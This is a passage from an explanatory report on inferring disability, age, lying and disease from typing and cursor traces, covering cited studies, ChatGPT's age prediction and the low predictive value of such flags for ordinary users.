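| Dictation | Whole phrases that appear without key presses | Pasted text, or a user whose hands are busy |
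| Eye-controlled pointer | A pause of nearly equal length before every click | Another tool that clicks when the pointer stops |
| On-screen keyboard | Letters that appear one at a time, perhaps without normal key events | A tablet user with no physical keyboard |

None of these patterns identifies a medical condition. Someone who uses a screen reader may be blind, have low vision, find reading difficult, or be a web developer testing the page. Dictation is so common that it is weak evidence of any disability. But a site's operator could combine several clues over many visits and become fairly confident that a person relied on assistive technology, even without knowing why.

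Dyslexia would be harder to recognise because it doesn't require a special input method. It might cause longer pauses and more corrections in words with unusual spellings. Someone writing in a second language could produce the same pattern, and autocorrect would hide part of it in both cases.

An operator could use these clues to make a page easier to navigate, but offering every user a setting that does this would be more reliable. Guessing from behaviour can also harm disabled users when the purpose has nothing to do with disability. For example, a bot detector that flags clicks made without first moving the pointer to the button could classify a screen-reader user as a program and block them from the site.

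## Age

Healthy people also tend to type more slowly as they get older, which made some of the studies of disease harder to interpret. A chatbot's operator may want to know a user's age because many products treat children and adults differently. Researchers have estimated adults' ages from typing and distinguished young children from adults. There is much less evidence that behavioural traces can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

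### From key presses to an estimated age

Moon, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability*, asked 177 healthy adults in South Korea to use a special Android keyboard for an average of 25 weeks each. The app logged when each key went down and came up, and the kind of key (such as a Korean letter, an English letter or delete). It did not log the text, so the researchers estimated age without reading a word that anyone wrote. They did this in five steps:

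1. They discarded each person's first week, to give people time to get used to the keyboard, and any key press longer than five seconds.
2. They divided the remaining data into typing sessions. A session ended when the keyboard closed or after eight seconds without a key press. This produced about 2.6 million sessions, of which they dropped the 3.4 per cent that contained implausibly fast typing.
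3. They calculated 43 features. Fifteen described the speed and amount of typing, and the other 28 described how much those measures varied.
4. They took the median of each feature in every six-hour block, so a week became a sequence of 28 sets of medians.
5. They gave each week to an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps, and trained it to output an age.

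The researchers tested the network only on people whose typing was not in its training data. Because 125 participants were under 30 and only 52 were older, the researchers split the younger participants into seven small groups, combined each group with all 52 older participants, and averaged the results.

Estimates based only on the 15 measures of speed and amount of typing had a mean absolute error of 3.69 years and accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in age (R² = 0.71). With all 43 features, the error rose slightly to 3.88 years. It was 3.70 years with the speed measures alone and 6.33 years with the amount measures alone.

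An error of 3.69 years is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the simpler models was off by only 6.43 years on average despite accounting for just 1 per cent of the variation in age. Moon and colleagues also adjusted the models' settings to get the best results in these tests, so the error might be larger for a new group of people.

More data from the same person would probably not improve the estimate much. After a change in training to make each person's estimates more consistent, the error fell to 3.60 years, and a typical person's estimates varied by only about 1.2 years from week to week, so most of the error was the same every week. If the network estimates a 30-year-old's age as 37 this month, its estimate will probably still be about 37 next month.

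Evenings and nights were the most informative times. The table gives the error when the network had data from only some parts of the day.

| Hours used | Mean absolute error (years) |
|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | 4.61 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 4.50 |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 4.43 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 4.34 |
| 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 3.95 |
| All day | 3.69 |

The best single block predicted age only about three months more accurately than the worst. People under 30 typed most at 11 p.m., when those in their forties and fifties were typing slightly less. But adding the amount of typing to typing speed barely improved the predictions, so this difference in habits can't explain much of the network's accuracy.

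The study can't show that typing separates minors from adults. It was open to people aged 14 to 69, but the youngest participant was 19 and the oldest 58. The average error is also larger than the gap between a 16-year-old and a 19-year-old. The researchers excluded anyone with a diagnosed physical or psychiatric illness, so they don't know what age the network would estimate for a 35-year-old whose illness slows their typing. They suggest that a sudden jump of 10 or 20 years in someone's estimated age could reflect stress, lack of sleep or the start of a disease.

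### Children and adults

*Could We Distinguish Child Users from Adults Using Keystroke Dynamics?* (Uzun, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2015) compared 50 children aged 10 to 14 with 50 adults aged 18 to 49. Everyone copied a short Turkish phrase and a ten-character password five times each, using the same model of keyboard. The best classifier had an equal error rate of 8.8 per cent, meaning that it misclassified 8.8 per cent of the children's samples and the same share of the adults'. Comparing only the total time taken to type the phrase gave an error rate of 10.4 per cent, so most of the information was in the children's slower typing.

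That slowness may have come from inexperience as much as age. Thirty-four of the 50 children used a computer for less than an hour a day, compared with two of the adults. Such a program could misclassify an adult who rarely types as a child, or a 14-year-old who spends every evening messaging friends as an adult.

The program was also easy to fool. The researchers asked 20 adults to type like a primary-school pupil, and most of them slowed down. Even after training on examples of this imitation, the best classifier misclassified 28 per cent of the imitated samples as children's. Its error rate on genuine samples also rose, from 10 to 15.7 per cent. A child would find it harder to imitate an adult, because that would mean typing faster than they can, but they could get around this by pasting or dictating the text.

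Studies of touchscreens report higher accuracy, mostly with younger children. In *Kid on The Phone! Toward Automatic Detection of Children on Mobile Devices*, Nguyen, Roy and Memon (2018) aimed to have a phone detect when a parent had handed it to a child. They recorded 25 children aged 3 to 12 and 25 adults aged 24 to 66, most of them the children's parents, comparing pictures, playing a game and browsing YouTube. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 from a single swipe, and 0.99 from either eight swipes in a row or five seconds of data from the phone's motion sensors. The size of the touch alone gave an AUC of only about 0.6 from one swipe, so small fingers were not the main clue.

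These figures are probably too high because the researchers appear to have tested the program on people whose other gestures were in its training data. Uzun and colleagues avoided this by not splitting any person's samples between training and testing. Only six of the children in the touchscreen study were 9 or older, and the program needed about 14 swipes to recognise them as reliably as it recognised the younger children from eight swipes.

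Most of the earlier touchscreen studies that Nguyen and colleagues review covered children aged 3 to 6, with accuracies of 84 to 96 per cent from a single gesture. Uzun and colleagues called it an open problem whether mouse movements reveal a person's age group.

| Study | Behavioural trace | Younger group | Older group | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzun and colleagues | Typing on a computer keyboard | 50 people aged 10–14 | 50 people aged 18–49 | 8.8% equal error rate |
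| Nguyen and colleagues | Swipes on a phone | 25 people aged 3–12 | 25 people aged 24–66 | AUC of 0.99 after eight swipes |
| Moon and colleagues | Typing on a phone | None under 19 | 177 people aged 19–58 | Average error of 3.6 years |

None of the three studies included anyone aged 15, 16 or 17. Uzun and colleagues excluded these ages because they are hard to assign to either group, but a chatbot with a minimum age of 18 would have to distinguish them from adults.

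### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.

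The stated signals do not include keystroke timing. Both lists give examples and may be incomplete, and a phrase like "how and when your account is used" could cover many kinds of data. But there is no documented evidence that ChatGPT estimates age from typing rhythm.

The hours when someone is active might reveal more about teenagers than they did about the adults in the Korean study. A user who is inactive during school hours from September to June and active all day in July is probably a pupil, or perhaps a teacher. OpenAI has not published how much each signal contributes.

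Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically given users it judges to be under 18 a version called ChatGPT for Teens (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). These users keep their accounts but see no advertisements and less content such as graphic violence, extreme dieting advice and sexual or romantic roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language with them and not imply that it has feelings. If a teenager seems to be trying to avoid doing their homework, ChatGPT can direct them to a mode that works through the problem step by step.

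An adult who gave a date of birth when opening the account can still be placed in the teen version, sometimes after months of normal use, because the prediction can change. OpenAI then notifies the user by email and with a prompt in ChatGPT. To appeal, the user opens the account settings and proves their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images, and stops predicting the user's age once they have verified it.

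An adult who wants to avoid the profiling therefore has to show a face or an identity document. In late 2026, this option was not open to everyone. OpenAI promises it to adults whom a new prediction moves out of the adult version, but says availability otherwise varies by account. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in the teen version and felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticised OpenAI for calling the selfie check "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometric.

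Mistaking a teenager for an adult is harder to correct than the reverse, because a parent can't verify the teenager's age for them. OpenAI advises parents to talk to their child about verifying it, but a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to agree.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. The best available figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point, the system misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the around 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

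The 12 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often the system mistakes adults for minors. OpenAI says it chooses the safer, teen version when it is unsure, which means accepting more errors about adults. For every 100 million adult users, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would put a million in the teen version.

### Protecting minors and profiling everyone

Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer honestly. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, consider behaviour harder to fake, because an older relative can pass a single check for a child but can't easily change the whole history of an account. Continuous age prediction can also detect when a child starts using a parent's account, and it requires no action from most adults.

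The potential harm to minors is serious. Engadget reported that when OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults, its council on wellbeing and AI warned that these conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access.

An age-inference system has to profile every user to find the minority who are children. It tends to work better with more data, which gives operators a reason to collect more and keep it longer. It can't judge a new account well, so operators may push people to log in, while children may keep opening new accounts. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well age inference works. They rate the assurance it offers as low and doubt that a system can easily distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old by their behaviour.

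In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 16 per cent of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to guess age. About 38 per cent were comfortable with a face scan or voice print, and two-thirds with showing an official identity card. Teenagers, whom the tracking is meant to protect, also found it invasive. Lueks and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because platforms already track their users to sell advertising.

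OpenAI already has ChatGPT users' conversations and times of use, so predicting age from these adds a new inference about users but requires little new data collection. Using keystroke timing would require collecting additional data that can also reflect disease, and no study described here shows that it would improve age prediction around the threshold of 18. The case for adding it is therefore weak on present evidence.

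Lueks and colleagues report a suggestion that operators use age inference only to decide who needs a more precise check. ChatGPT's system resembles this, except that it restricts adults flagged as minors before the check. Checking first would spare adults the restrictions but leave minors unprotected until they responded.

Correctly predicting a child's age protects them only if the teen version of ChatGPT works. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in which some safeguards worked and others failed. Testers posing as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent talked for up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. If OpenAI enforced that limit with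 its current age prediction, adults misjudged as minors would lose all access to ChatGPT until they proved their age.

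## Deception

A teenager may give a false date of birth to get the adult version of a chatbot, and the operator can't easily check it. Researchers have tried to detect lies like this from how long people take to answer, how directly they move the cursor and how many mistakes they make. Several studies report accuracies above 90 per cent, but most of that accuracy comes from the mistakes. Timing and movement alone have been much less accurate.

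### Why lying can take longer

An honest person asked for their birthday only has to remember it. A liar also has to hold back the true date, make up a false one and check that it fits everything else they have said. According to the effort theory of lying, this extra work makes liars slower and more prone to mistakes. *Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, links the effort to three mental abilities: holding the truth in working memory, suppressing it, and switching between honest and false answers.

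The theory also predicts that a liar's cursor will take a less direct path. In *Investigating the Effect of Insurance Fraud on Mouse Usage in Human-Computer Interactions*, Hibbeln, Jenkins and colleagues (2014) explain that the brain starts to prepare a movement for every action a person considers. A liar's hand may therefore drift towards the true answer before turning to the false one. Mental effort also makes aiming less precise, and the brain compensates by slowing the hand.

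In computer experiments, people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants, who each lied in some answers and told the truth in others. Lies took about one standard deviation longer, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But two earlier meta-analyses of lying in interviews had found differences of only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, neither statistically significant.

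Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that the interview studies measured response times poorly. Many used stopwatches, collected few answers and didn't tell people to respond quickly. The researchers recommend at least 20 lies and 20 truths per person. A chatbot's operator could time answers precisely, but an ordinary chat would share the interviews' other two weaknesses, because users write at their own pace and seldom answer 40 similar questions.

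If lying uses up mental capacity, as the effort theory holds, a second task should slow lies more than truths. This prediction has failed so far. In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues combined 21 studies with 792 participants. Truths were again faster than lies, but they found no evidence that a second task widened this gap.

### Unexpected questions

Preparation removes much of the effort of lying. A liar who has memorised a false birth date can give it almost as quickly as their real one. Investigators therefore ask about something that follows from the date but that the liar probably hasn't rehearsed, such as the star sign. Most people born on 3 May know they are a Taurus, while someone who learned the date an hour ago has to work it out.

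Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori (2017), in *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics*, tested this on 40 Italians. Half learned a false identity from a fake identity card that carried their own photo, and the others used their real identities. Everyone answered 32 yes-or-no questions by clicking a box in one of the top corners of the screen. There were three kinds of question:

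- Expected questions covered facts on the card, such as the town of residence.
- Unexpected questions covered facts that follow from those, such as age, star sign or region.
- Control questions covered facts that nobody could hide, such as hair colour.

The researchers trained four machine-learning models on four measures: the number of wrong answers, the area between the cursor's path and a straight line, the time the cursor took to reach the point farthest from that line, and the cursor's height about 29 per cent of the way through the movement. The area was almost three times as large for liars as for honest people. They then tested the trained models on 20 new people, half of them liars. The ranges in the table cover the results of all four models.

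| What the program used | Accuracy in the original 40 people | Accuracy in the 20 new people |
|---|---|---|
| All questions and all four measures | 90–95% | 95% |
| Control questions only | 50–62.5% | 30–60% |
| Expected questions only | 65–67.5% | 50–55% |
| Unexpected questions only | 87.5–95% | 90–100% |
| All questions, without the number of wrong answers | 70–77.5% | 65–70% |
| Only the number of wrong answers | 77.5–85% | 95–100% |

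The method worked only with unexpected questions. On expected ones, its accuracy with new people was barely above chance. The last two rows show that it also depended on liars giving wrong answers. Liars got 34 per cent of the unexpected questions wrong, compared with 2 per cent for honest people. A program that checked each answer against the stated birth date and address would have caught nearly all the new liars without any cursor data. With cursor data alone, the method was right about two times in three.

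The mistakes also suggest that the test detected unfamiliarity with the facts more than lying. Half of the unexpected questions named a wrong star sign, region or age, so "no" was the truthful answer for everyone. Liars still got 18 per cent of these wrong, while honest people got none wrong. To reject a wrong region, liars had to work out which region their false birthplace was in. Monaro and colleagues suggest that a liar's frame of mind carries over to truthful answers, but the control questions didn't expose the liars, as they should have if that were the main cause.

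### Keyboards and interviews

The same laboratory in Padua has repeated the test with other kinds of answer. In *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics*, Monaro, Galante and colleagues (2018) had 60 people type answers to 18 questions. The programs correctly classified 90 to 100 per cent of the 20 people held back for testing, and 86 to 91 per cent of a separate online group of 151 people with an average age of 41. Without the number of wrong answers as an input, their accuracy on the 20 test participants fell to about 68 per cent.

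Typing rhythm did less to distinguish liars from honest people than the study's title suggests. Liars took longer to press the first key and to finish the answer. In the researchers' example of a typical pair, the liar started after about 3.5 seconds and the honest person after 1.6. No other timing measure, including hold time and flight time, differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple tests.

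*The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times* (Monaro, Zampieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 50 people answered questions by pressing one of two keys. A program correctly classified nine of ten new people as honest or faking their identity. The unexpected questions covered postcodes, telephone area codes and whether a birthplace was just north of a particular city. Honest participants got 11 per cent of these wrong, perhaps because some were harder.

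Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024) moved the test to spoken interviews in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*. Sixty students answered 36 open questions face to face, half of them under a false identity that they had studied for five minutes. The researchers measured the silence between the end of each question and the first meaningful word, ignoring sounds such as "um".

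| Type of question | Average delay, honest | Average delay, lying |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Expected | 0.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Unexpected | 1.7 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The best program used these delays and the number of mistakes to classify 98 per cent of the people correctly. Liars got 4.7 of the 12 unexpected questions wrong on average, and honest people 0.9. Mistakes were again the most informative measure, followed closely by the delay on unexpected questions. Liars also hesitated longer on control questions, which they answered truthfully. This gives some support to the idea that switching between lies and truths itself slows people down, although the Padua mouse and keyboard studies had found little or no sign of this.

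Accuracy was lower in the two tests that come closest to practical use. The program was right 74 per cent of the time when it classified single answers to unexpected questions instead of whole interviews, and 81 to 83 per cent of the time when it compared each person's answers with their own answers to easier questions. Melis and colleagues recommend such a personal baseline because delays and mistakes increase with age. All their participants were in their twenties, so there were few age-related differences for a baseline to correct.

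The results agree with one another, but they aren't independent, because Giuseppe Sartori co-authored all of these identity experiments. One interviewer also conducted all the interviews in the 2024 study, and the researchers recommend that future interviewers not know who is lying. Research from elsewhere provides some support for the questions themselves. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an interview study by Vrij and colleagues in which unanticipated questions, such as a request to draw the layout of a place, allowed the researchers to classify 80 per cent of the participants correctly.

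### Practised liars

The participants had minutes to learn their false identities. Someone who has used a false identity for years may know its star sign and postcode as well as their own, and so may be harder to detect. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* raises a similar doubt about people who have faked an illness for years.

Experiments on practice at lying have mostly used simple tasks. *When deception becomes easy* describes one in which some people had to lie in 75 per cent of their answers and others in 25 per cent. According to *Learning to Lie*, the results showed that lying becomes easier while people are lying often and harder while they are mostly telling the truth. These results don't settle whether the benefit lasts, and *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* describes a continuing debate, with conflicting findings, about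 whether practice can remove the delay.

In a separate analysis of 17 studies with 348 participants, Suchotzki and colleagues found that people could use deliberate strategies to defeat tests based on response time. Monaro's team argues that its keyboard test would be harder to beat because nobody could control so many measures at once, but didn't test this. The team also didn't test liars who knew in advance what kind of question to expect and could look up answers, such as a star sign and a postcode, before starting.

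It is also unclear how well the results apply to people who choose to lie. According to *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, the experiments in the large meta-analysis lack self-initiated lying, a key part of real deception. The Padua participants lied because a researcher told them to, and those in the interview study received no reward and risked no punishment. Melis and colleagues expect higher stakes to make the signs of lying clearer, but higher stakes would also give liars a reason to prepare.

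### Honest people who look like liars

Half of the participants in most of these tests were lying, whereas most people who fill in a form are honest, so even a low rate of false alarms could flag many honest people. An operator might also have no confirmed liars to train a program on. Monaro and colleagues simulated this in the keyboard study by training a program only on honest people and having it flag anyone who answered unusually. It caught all ten new liars but also flagged three of the ten new honest people.

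There is little evidence about the groups most at risk of false alarms:

- **Second-language users.** The online keyboard study excluded people whose first language wasn't Italian, and the two-key study admitted only native speakers, because slow reading could affect the times. A real service would have to judge these people too.
- **Anxious people.** Lie detectors that measure stress can mistake an honest person's fear of disbelief for guilt. Tests of mental effort don't fully avoid the problem. Schneider, who also worked on the fraud studies below, and his colleagues predicted that negative emotions such as frustration would make people move the cursor more slowly and less directly, which is what the fraud researchers expect of liars.
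- **People with depression.** In *The Detection of Malingering*, honest people with depression moved the cursor about as directly as healthy honest people, while people who were pretending to be depressed took a more roundabout path. This is reassuring, but it is a comparison of average paths, which can hide individual false alarms.
- **Disabled people.** The Padua studies give no error rates for them. A tremor lengthens the cursor's path and a switch device delays every answer, so a program trained on students could easily mistake either for a sign of lying.

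Some honest people don't know the answers. A person with no interest in astrology may not know their star sign, and someone who moved last week may not know their new postcode.

### Cursor movements and fraud

In experiments on fraud, participants decide for themselves whether to cheat, which avoids one weakness of the identity tests. Hibbeln and colleagues gave 54 people at a German university six imaginary car accidents to report on an insurer's website. The policy didn't cover the first 600 coins of damage, and participants read in the instructions that the insurer couldn't verify any claim. Half the participants first signed a promise to be honest, which reduced cheating. Overall, people inflated about 43 per cent of the repair costs and marked false damage on the picture of the car in 21 per cent of cases.

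| Average | Repair costs, honest | Repair costs, inflated | Damage picture, honest | Damage picture, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 13.9 | 19.5 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Cursor distance beyond the minimum (scaled units) | 4.34 | 5.76 | 7.31 | 9.10 |
| Cursor speed (pixels per millisecond) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Clicks | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in speed on the repair-cost page. But people who inflated their claims also marked more damaged areas on the damage picture, an average of 4.4 instead of 3.0. This could account for about two-thirds of their extra clicks and could also explain their longer paths. The researchers subtracted the shortest possible distance from each movement, but every additional movement still adds a small detour. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 1.3 units of extra distance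 per click for inflated claims and 1.5 for honest ones, so the individual movements of people who inflated their claims may have been no less direct.

The repair-cost page is better evidence, because people chose a single amount from a menu. Inflated claims took 5.7 seconds longer there on average, but times varied so much (a standard deviation of 18 seconds) that many honest claims must have taken longer than many false ones. Hibbeln and colleagues didn't test whether the data could identify a particular false claim, and they recommend a follow-up investigation whenever cursor movements look suspicious.

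The team later ran two more controlled experiments in which people could cheat for money, reported in *The Path of the Righteous* (Weinmann, Valacich and colleagues, 2022). Cheats again moved more slowly and less directly, and the effect grew with the size of the fraud. According to DWIH New York's *University of Cologne’s Prof. Markus Weinmann Leads German-American Research Team* (2023), cheats deviated 20 to 42 per cent more and moved 15 to 26 per cent more slowly. These are differences between group averages, so they don't show how many cheats a program would catch or how many honest people it would flag. None of the three experiments used real insurance claims or credit applications. The researchers hope that insurers will use the method to check claims as customers enter them.

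Some of the same researchers have proposed screening large numbers of people online for concealed knowledge. According to the University of Arizona's *What Your Computer Mouse Movements Might Reveal About You*, they had half of 66 participants commit a mock theft by taking an envelope from a university office. *Sleight of Hand* (Jenkins, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2019) reports that cursor movements produced significantly fewer false alarms than skin conductance, a traditional polygraph measure. Improving on a polygraph measure is a modest standard for mass screening.

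*Do privacy assurances work* used hidden software to track people's cursors as they answered questions about their weight, drinking, drug use and sex lives, and treated slow, indirect movements as a sign of lying. But a person may also pause because they are embarrassed or trying to remember how much they drink in a week.

### What companies say they detect

Companies that sell fraud detection make broader claims, often about something other than lying. FICO's *From Noise to Action* recommends looking for unusual behaviour that suggests someone is coaching a customer through a security check. Such a customer is usually the victim of a scam. FICO says early users of its Scam Signal product reduced the number of people scammed in real-time digital payments by up to 41 per cent. The product combines data from phone networks with customer and payment data, so the figure doesn't show how much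 typing or cursor movements contribute.

Bureau (2025), another vendor, says that the precision, efficiency and timing of mouse movements can reveal automated programs. Like Cloudflare's Precursor, this method is meant to distinguish software from people, so it would not flag a person who lies on a form.

Fraud specialists also look for nearly the opposite of what the effort theory predicts. An article from the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, says that fraud models are built to detect efficient, repetitive behaviour, which experienced honest customers now show too. Another of its articles warns that well-prepared fraudsters can look normal to software that checks for unusual behaviour. A criminal who has completed the same form 50 times will probably be quicker than a first-time customer, who may hesitate at every box.

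### What an assistant could add

A long delay is evidence that an answer took effort or that the facts were unfamiliar, but it doesn't show an intention to deceive. Someone who fills in a form for an elderly parent may have to work out the parent's age, just as a liar would. People also hesitate when they only slightly prefer one option to another. None of the identity experiments included a group who answered honestly about facts they had only just learned, which would have helped separate lying from unfamiliarity.

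An assistant would have an advantage over a website that only records how people complete a form, because it can choose its next question. Monaro's team sees the work of writing unexpected questions as an obstacle to using them online. A language model could write new ones for each user within seconds, so a liar would have no fixed list to learn. It could also mix in easy questions to establish a baseline and spread the test over several conversations. None of these studies tested such an assistant.

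Much of the benefit of asking follow-up questions would come from the content of the answers. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that they were born in 1998, and it asks when they started secondary school. If they give a year in which they would have been six, the contradiction is strong evidence that the birth year is false, even without timing data. If they give a plausible year after eight seconds, they may have calculated it, but many honest adults would also need to calculate it. The user could also look up the answer or ask another chatbot.

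An investigator can test a false birth date by asking for the star sign or age it implies, but many lies can't be tested this way. Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori (2018), in *Spotting Faked Identities via Mouse Dynamics Using Complex Questions*, give the example of a person who denies having dealt drugs in the last few months, which may imply nothing an investigator can ask about. The researchers instead tried combining several facts in one sentence, such as a name, a home town and a marital status. This classified up to 90 per cent of 40 people correctly, but the study still tested only false identities. If a user tells an assistant that they haven't been drinking, the assistant may have little to go on except a pause, and an honest user might pause to consider whether a glass of wine at lunch counts.

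## How far an inference about one person can be trusted

A program that classifies nine in ten people correctly in a laboratory can still be wrong about most of the ordinary users it flags as having a condition. In many studies, about half of the participants have the condition, whereas few of a chatbot's users do. Ordinary users also type on a wider range of devices and have a wider range of health problems than study participants.

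### What a flag is worth

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the condition, depends on the prevalence, which is the share of all users who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Alfalahi and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.82 for detecting mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease. If 2 per cent of an operator's 10,000 users had such an impairment, a program with that accuracy would flag 170 of the 200 affected users but also 1,764 of the 9,800 others, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be right. If the service attracted older people and 15 per cent of them were affected, about 45 per cent of its flags would be right.

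White and colleagues reported much lower false-positive rates (1 minus the specificity) for their search-log classifier for Parkinson's disease. The table applies their figures to a population in which 0.3 per cent have the disease.

| Method | Assumed prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, cognitive impairment | 50%, as in a study with equal groups | 85% | 18% | 83% |
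| Typing, cognitive impairment | 15% | 85% | 18% | 45% |
| Typing, cognitive impairment | 2% | 85% | 18% | 9% |
| Search logs, Parkinson's disease | 0.3% | 42% | 1% | 11% |
| Search logs, Parkinson's disease | 0.3% | 34.6% | 0.1% | 51% |

The 51 per cent figure depends on the classifier working as well on patients who never mention their diagnosis as on those who do. Only 703 of the 31.3 million searchers had disclosed a diagnosis. At the strictest setting, they would have received fewer than 1 per cent of the flags. Some of the other people flagged probably had the disease too, but the researchers had no medical records to show how many.

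A flag can be informative even when it is usually wrong. In the 2 per cent example, it raises the chance of impairment more than fourfold. That evidence would be far too weak for a diagnosis, but it might be enough for an advertiser who loses little by approaching the wrong person.

If 2 per cent of people have a condition, a program with a sensitivity of 0.85 would need a false-positive rate of about 1.7 per cent for half of its flags to be correct. A program that flags none of 43 healthy people could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 7 per cent. Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent would require testing about 3,000 healthy people without a false positive.

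### Clearly ill and clearly well participants

Specificity depends on who takes part in the study. Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson’s Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, excluded people with cognitive impairment, limited use of their arms or hands, or a sleep disorder, and anyone taking sedatives or antipsychotic drugs. Participants also had to use a laptop for at least half an hour a day. These rules make sense in an early test because they remove other causes of slow or uneven typing, but an operator's users include the people the study excluded.

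Even a modest number of users with hand problems other than Parkinson's disease could greatly increase false alarms from a program that detects Parkinson's. Suppose the program wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people and half of those with another hand problem. If one in ten users without Parkinson's has such a problem, the overall false-positive rate is 9.5 per cent, nearly double the 5 per cent found in a study that excluded them.

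Near-perfect results don't remove this difficulty. In *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement*, Adams (2017) reported AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 from the typing of 103 people, but noted that the technique could not distinguish Parkinson's disease from other conditions that affect movement. The Tappy dataset seems to come from the same sample, and Francesconi and colleagues' neural networks later reached an AUC of at most 0.71 on it.

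Some evidence suggests that software can distinguish similar conditions when it has more data. White and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish 309 searchers who had disclosed Parkinson's disease from 307 who had disclosed essential tremor, which also makes the hands shake. The AUC was 0.92, and it fell by 23 per cent when the researchers removed the data on cursor movement and scrolling. However, everyone in this test had one of the two conditions, so it did not measure whether the classifier could distinguish either from arthritis or an injured wrist.

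### From the clinic to the home

Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues tested the same people in the clinic and during everyday laptop use, which makes their comparison unusually clear. They trained Giancardo and colleagues' hold-time algorithm on clinic data from 31 other people, then applied it to 25 newly diagnosed patients and 27 healthy controls. Each participant copied a text for 15 minutes on a standard laptop in the clinic, then used their own laptop normally for about a week.

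The AUC for detecting Parkinson's disease from typing was 0.83 in the clinic and 0.76 at home. Sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.73 and specificity from 0.72 to 0.69. These falls were modest, but they occurred even though the researchers had almost 12 times as much usable typing from each person at home. According to *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology*, the correlation between the typing score and doctors' ratings of movement also fell, from 0.50 to 0.34. About 1 per cent of people over 60 have Parkinson's disease, so if an operator screened that age group with the accuracy measured at home, only about 2 per cent of the people flagged would have the disease.

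Iakovakis, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020), in *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning*, compared two groups of people typing in daily life. The AUC was 0.89 for 39 people whom doctors had examined, and 0.79 for a group of 253, made up of those 39 and others who reported their own health. The researchers suggest that grogginess after waking, depression and arthritis affected typing in the larger group. Some people may also have misreported their health. The confidence intervals overlap (0.80 to 0.96 and 0.66 to 0.91), so chance may explain part of the difference.

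### New devices and other changes

Changing devices can alter a trace as much as an illness might. *Insights from BB-MAS* (2019) describes data from participants who each typed on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. They held down the letter "e" for an average of 123 milliseconds on the desktop, 85 on the tablet and 90 on the phone, and their hold times varied much more on the desktop. Parkinson's disease also makes hold times longer and more variable, so a healthy person who moved from a phone to a desktop could appear to have developed symptoms unless the software kept a separate baseline for each device.

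Cursor logs don't always identify the device a person used. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* covered more than 19 million Bing users, but its logs did not show whether they used a mouse or a trackpad. A mouse involves the whole hand and a trackpad often only one finger, so the same degree of tremor might look different on each device.

Other everyday changes could cause similar mistakes. The studies described here don't measure how much accuracy each of them costs.

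| Change | Likely effect on the trace | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The user turns on autocorrect | Fewer deletions | Missing a real decline in accuracy |
| The user starts dictating | Few or no key presses | Treating missing data as a loss of ability |
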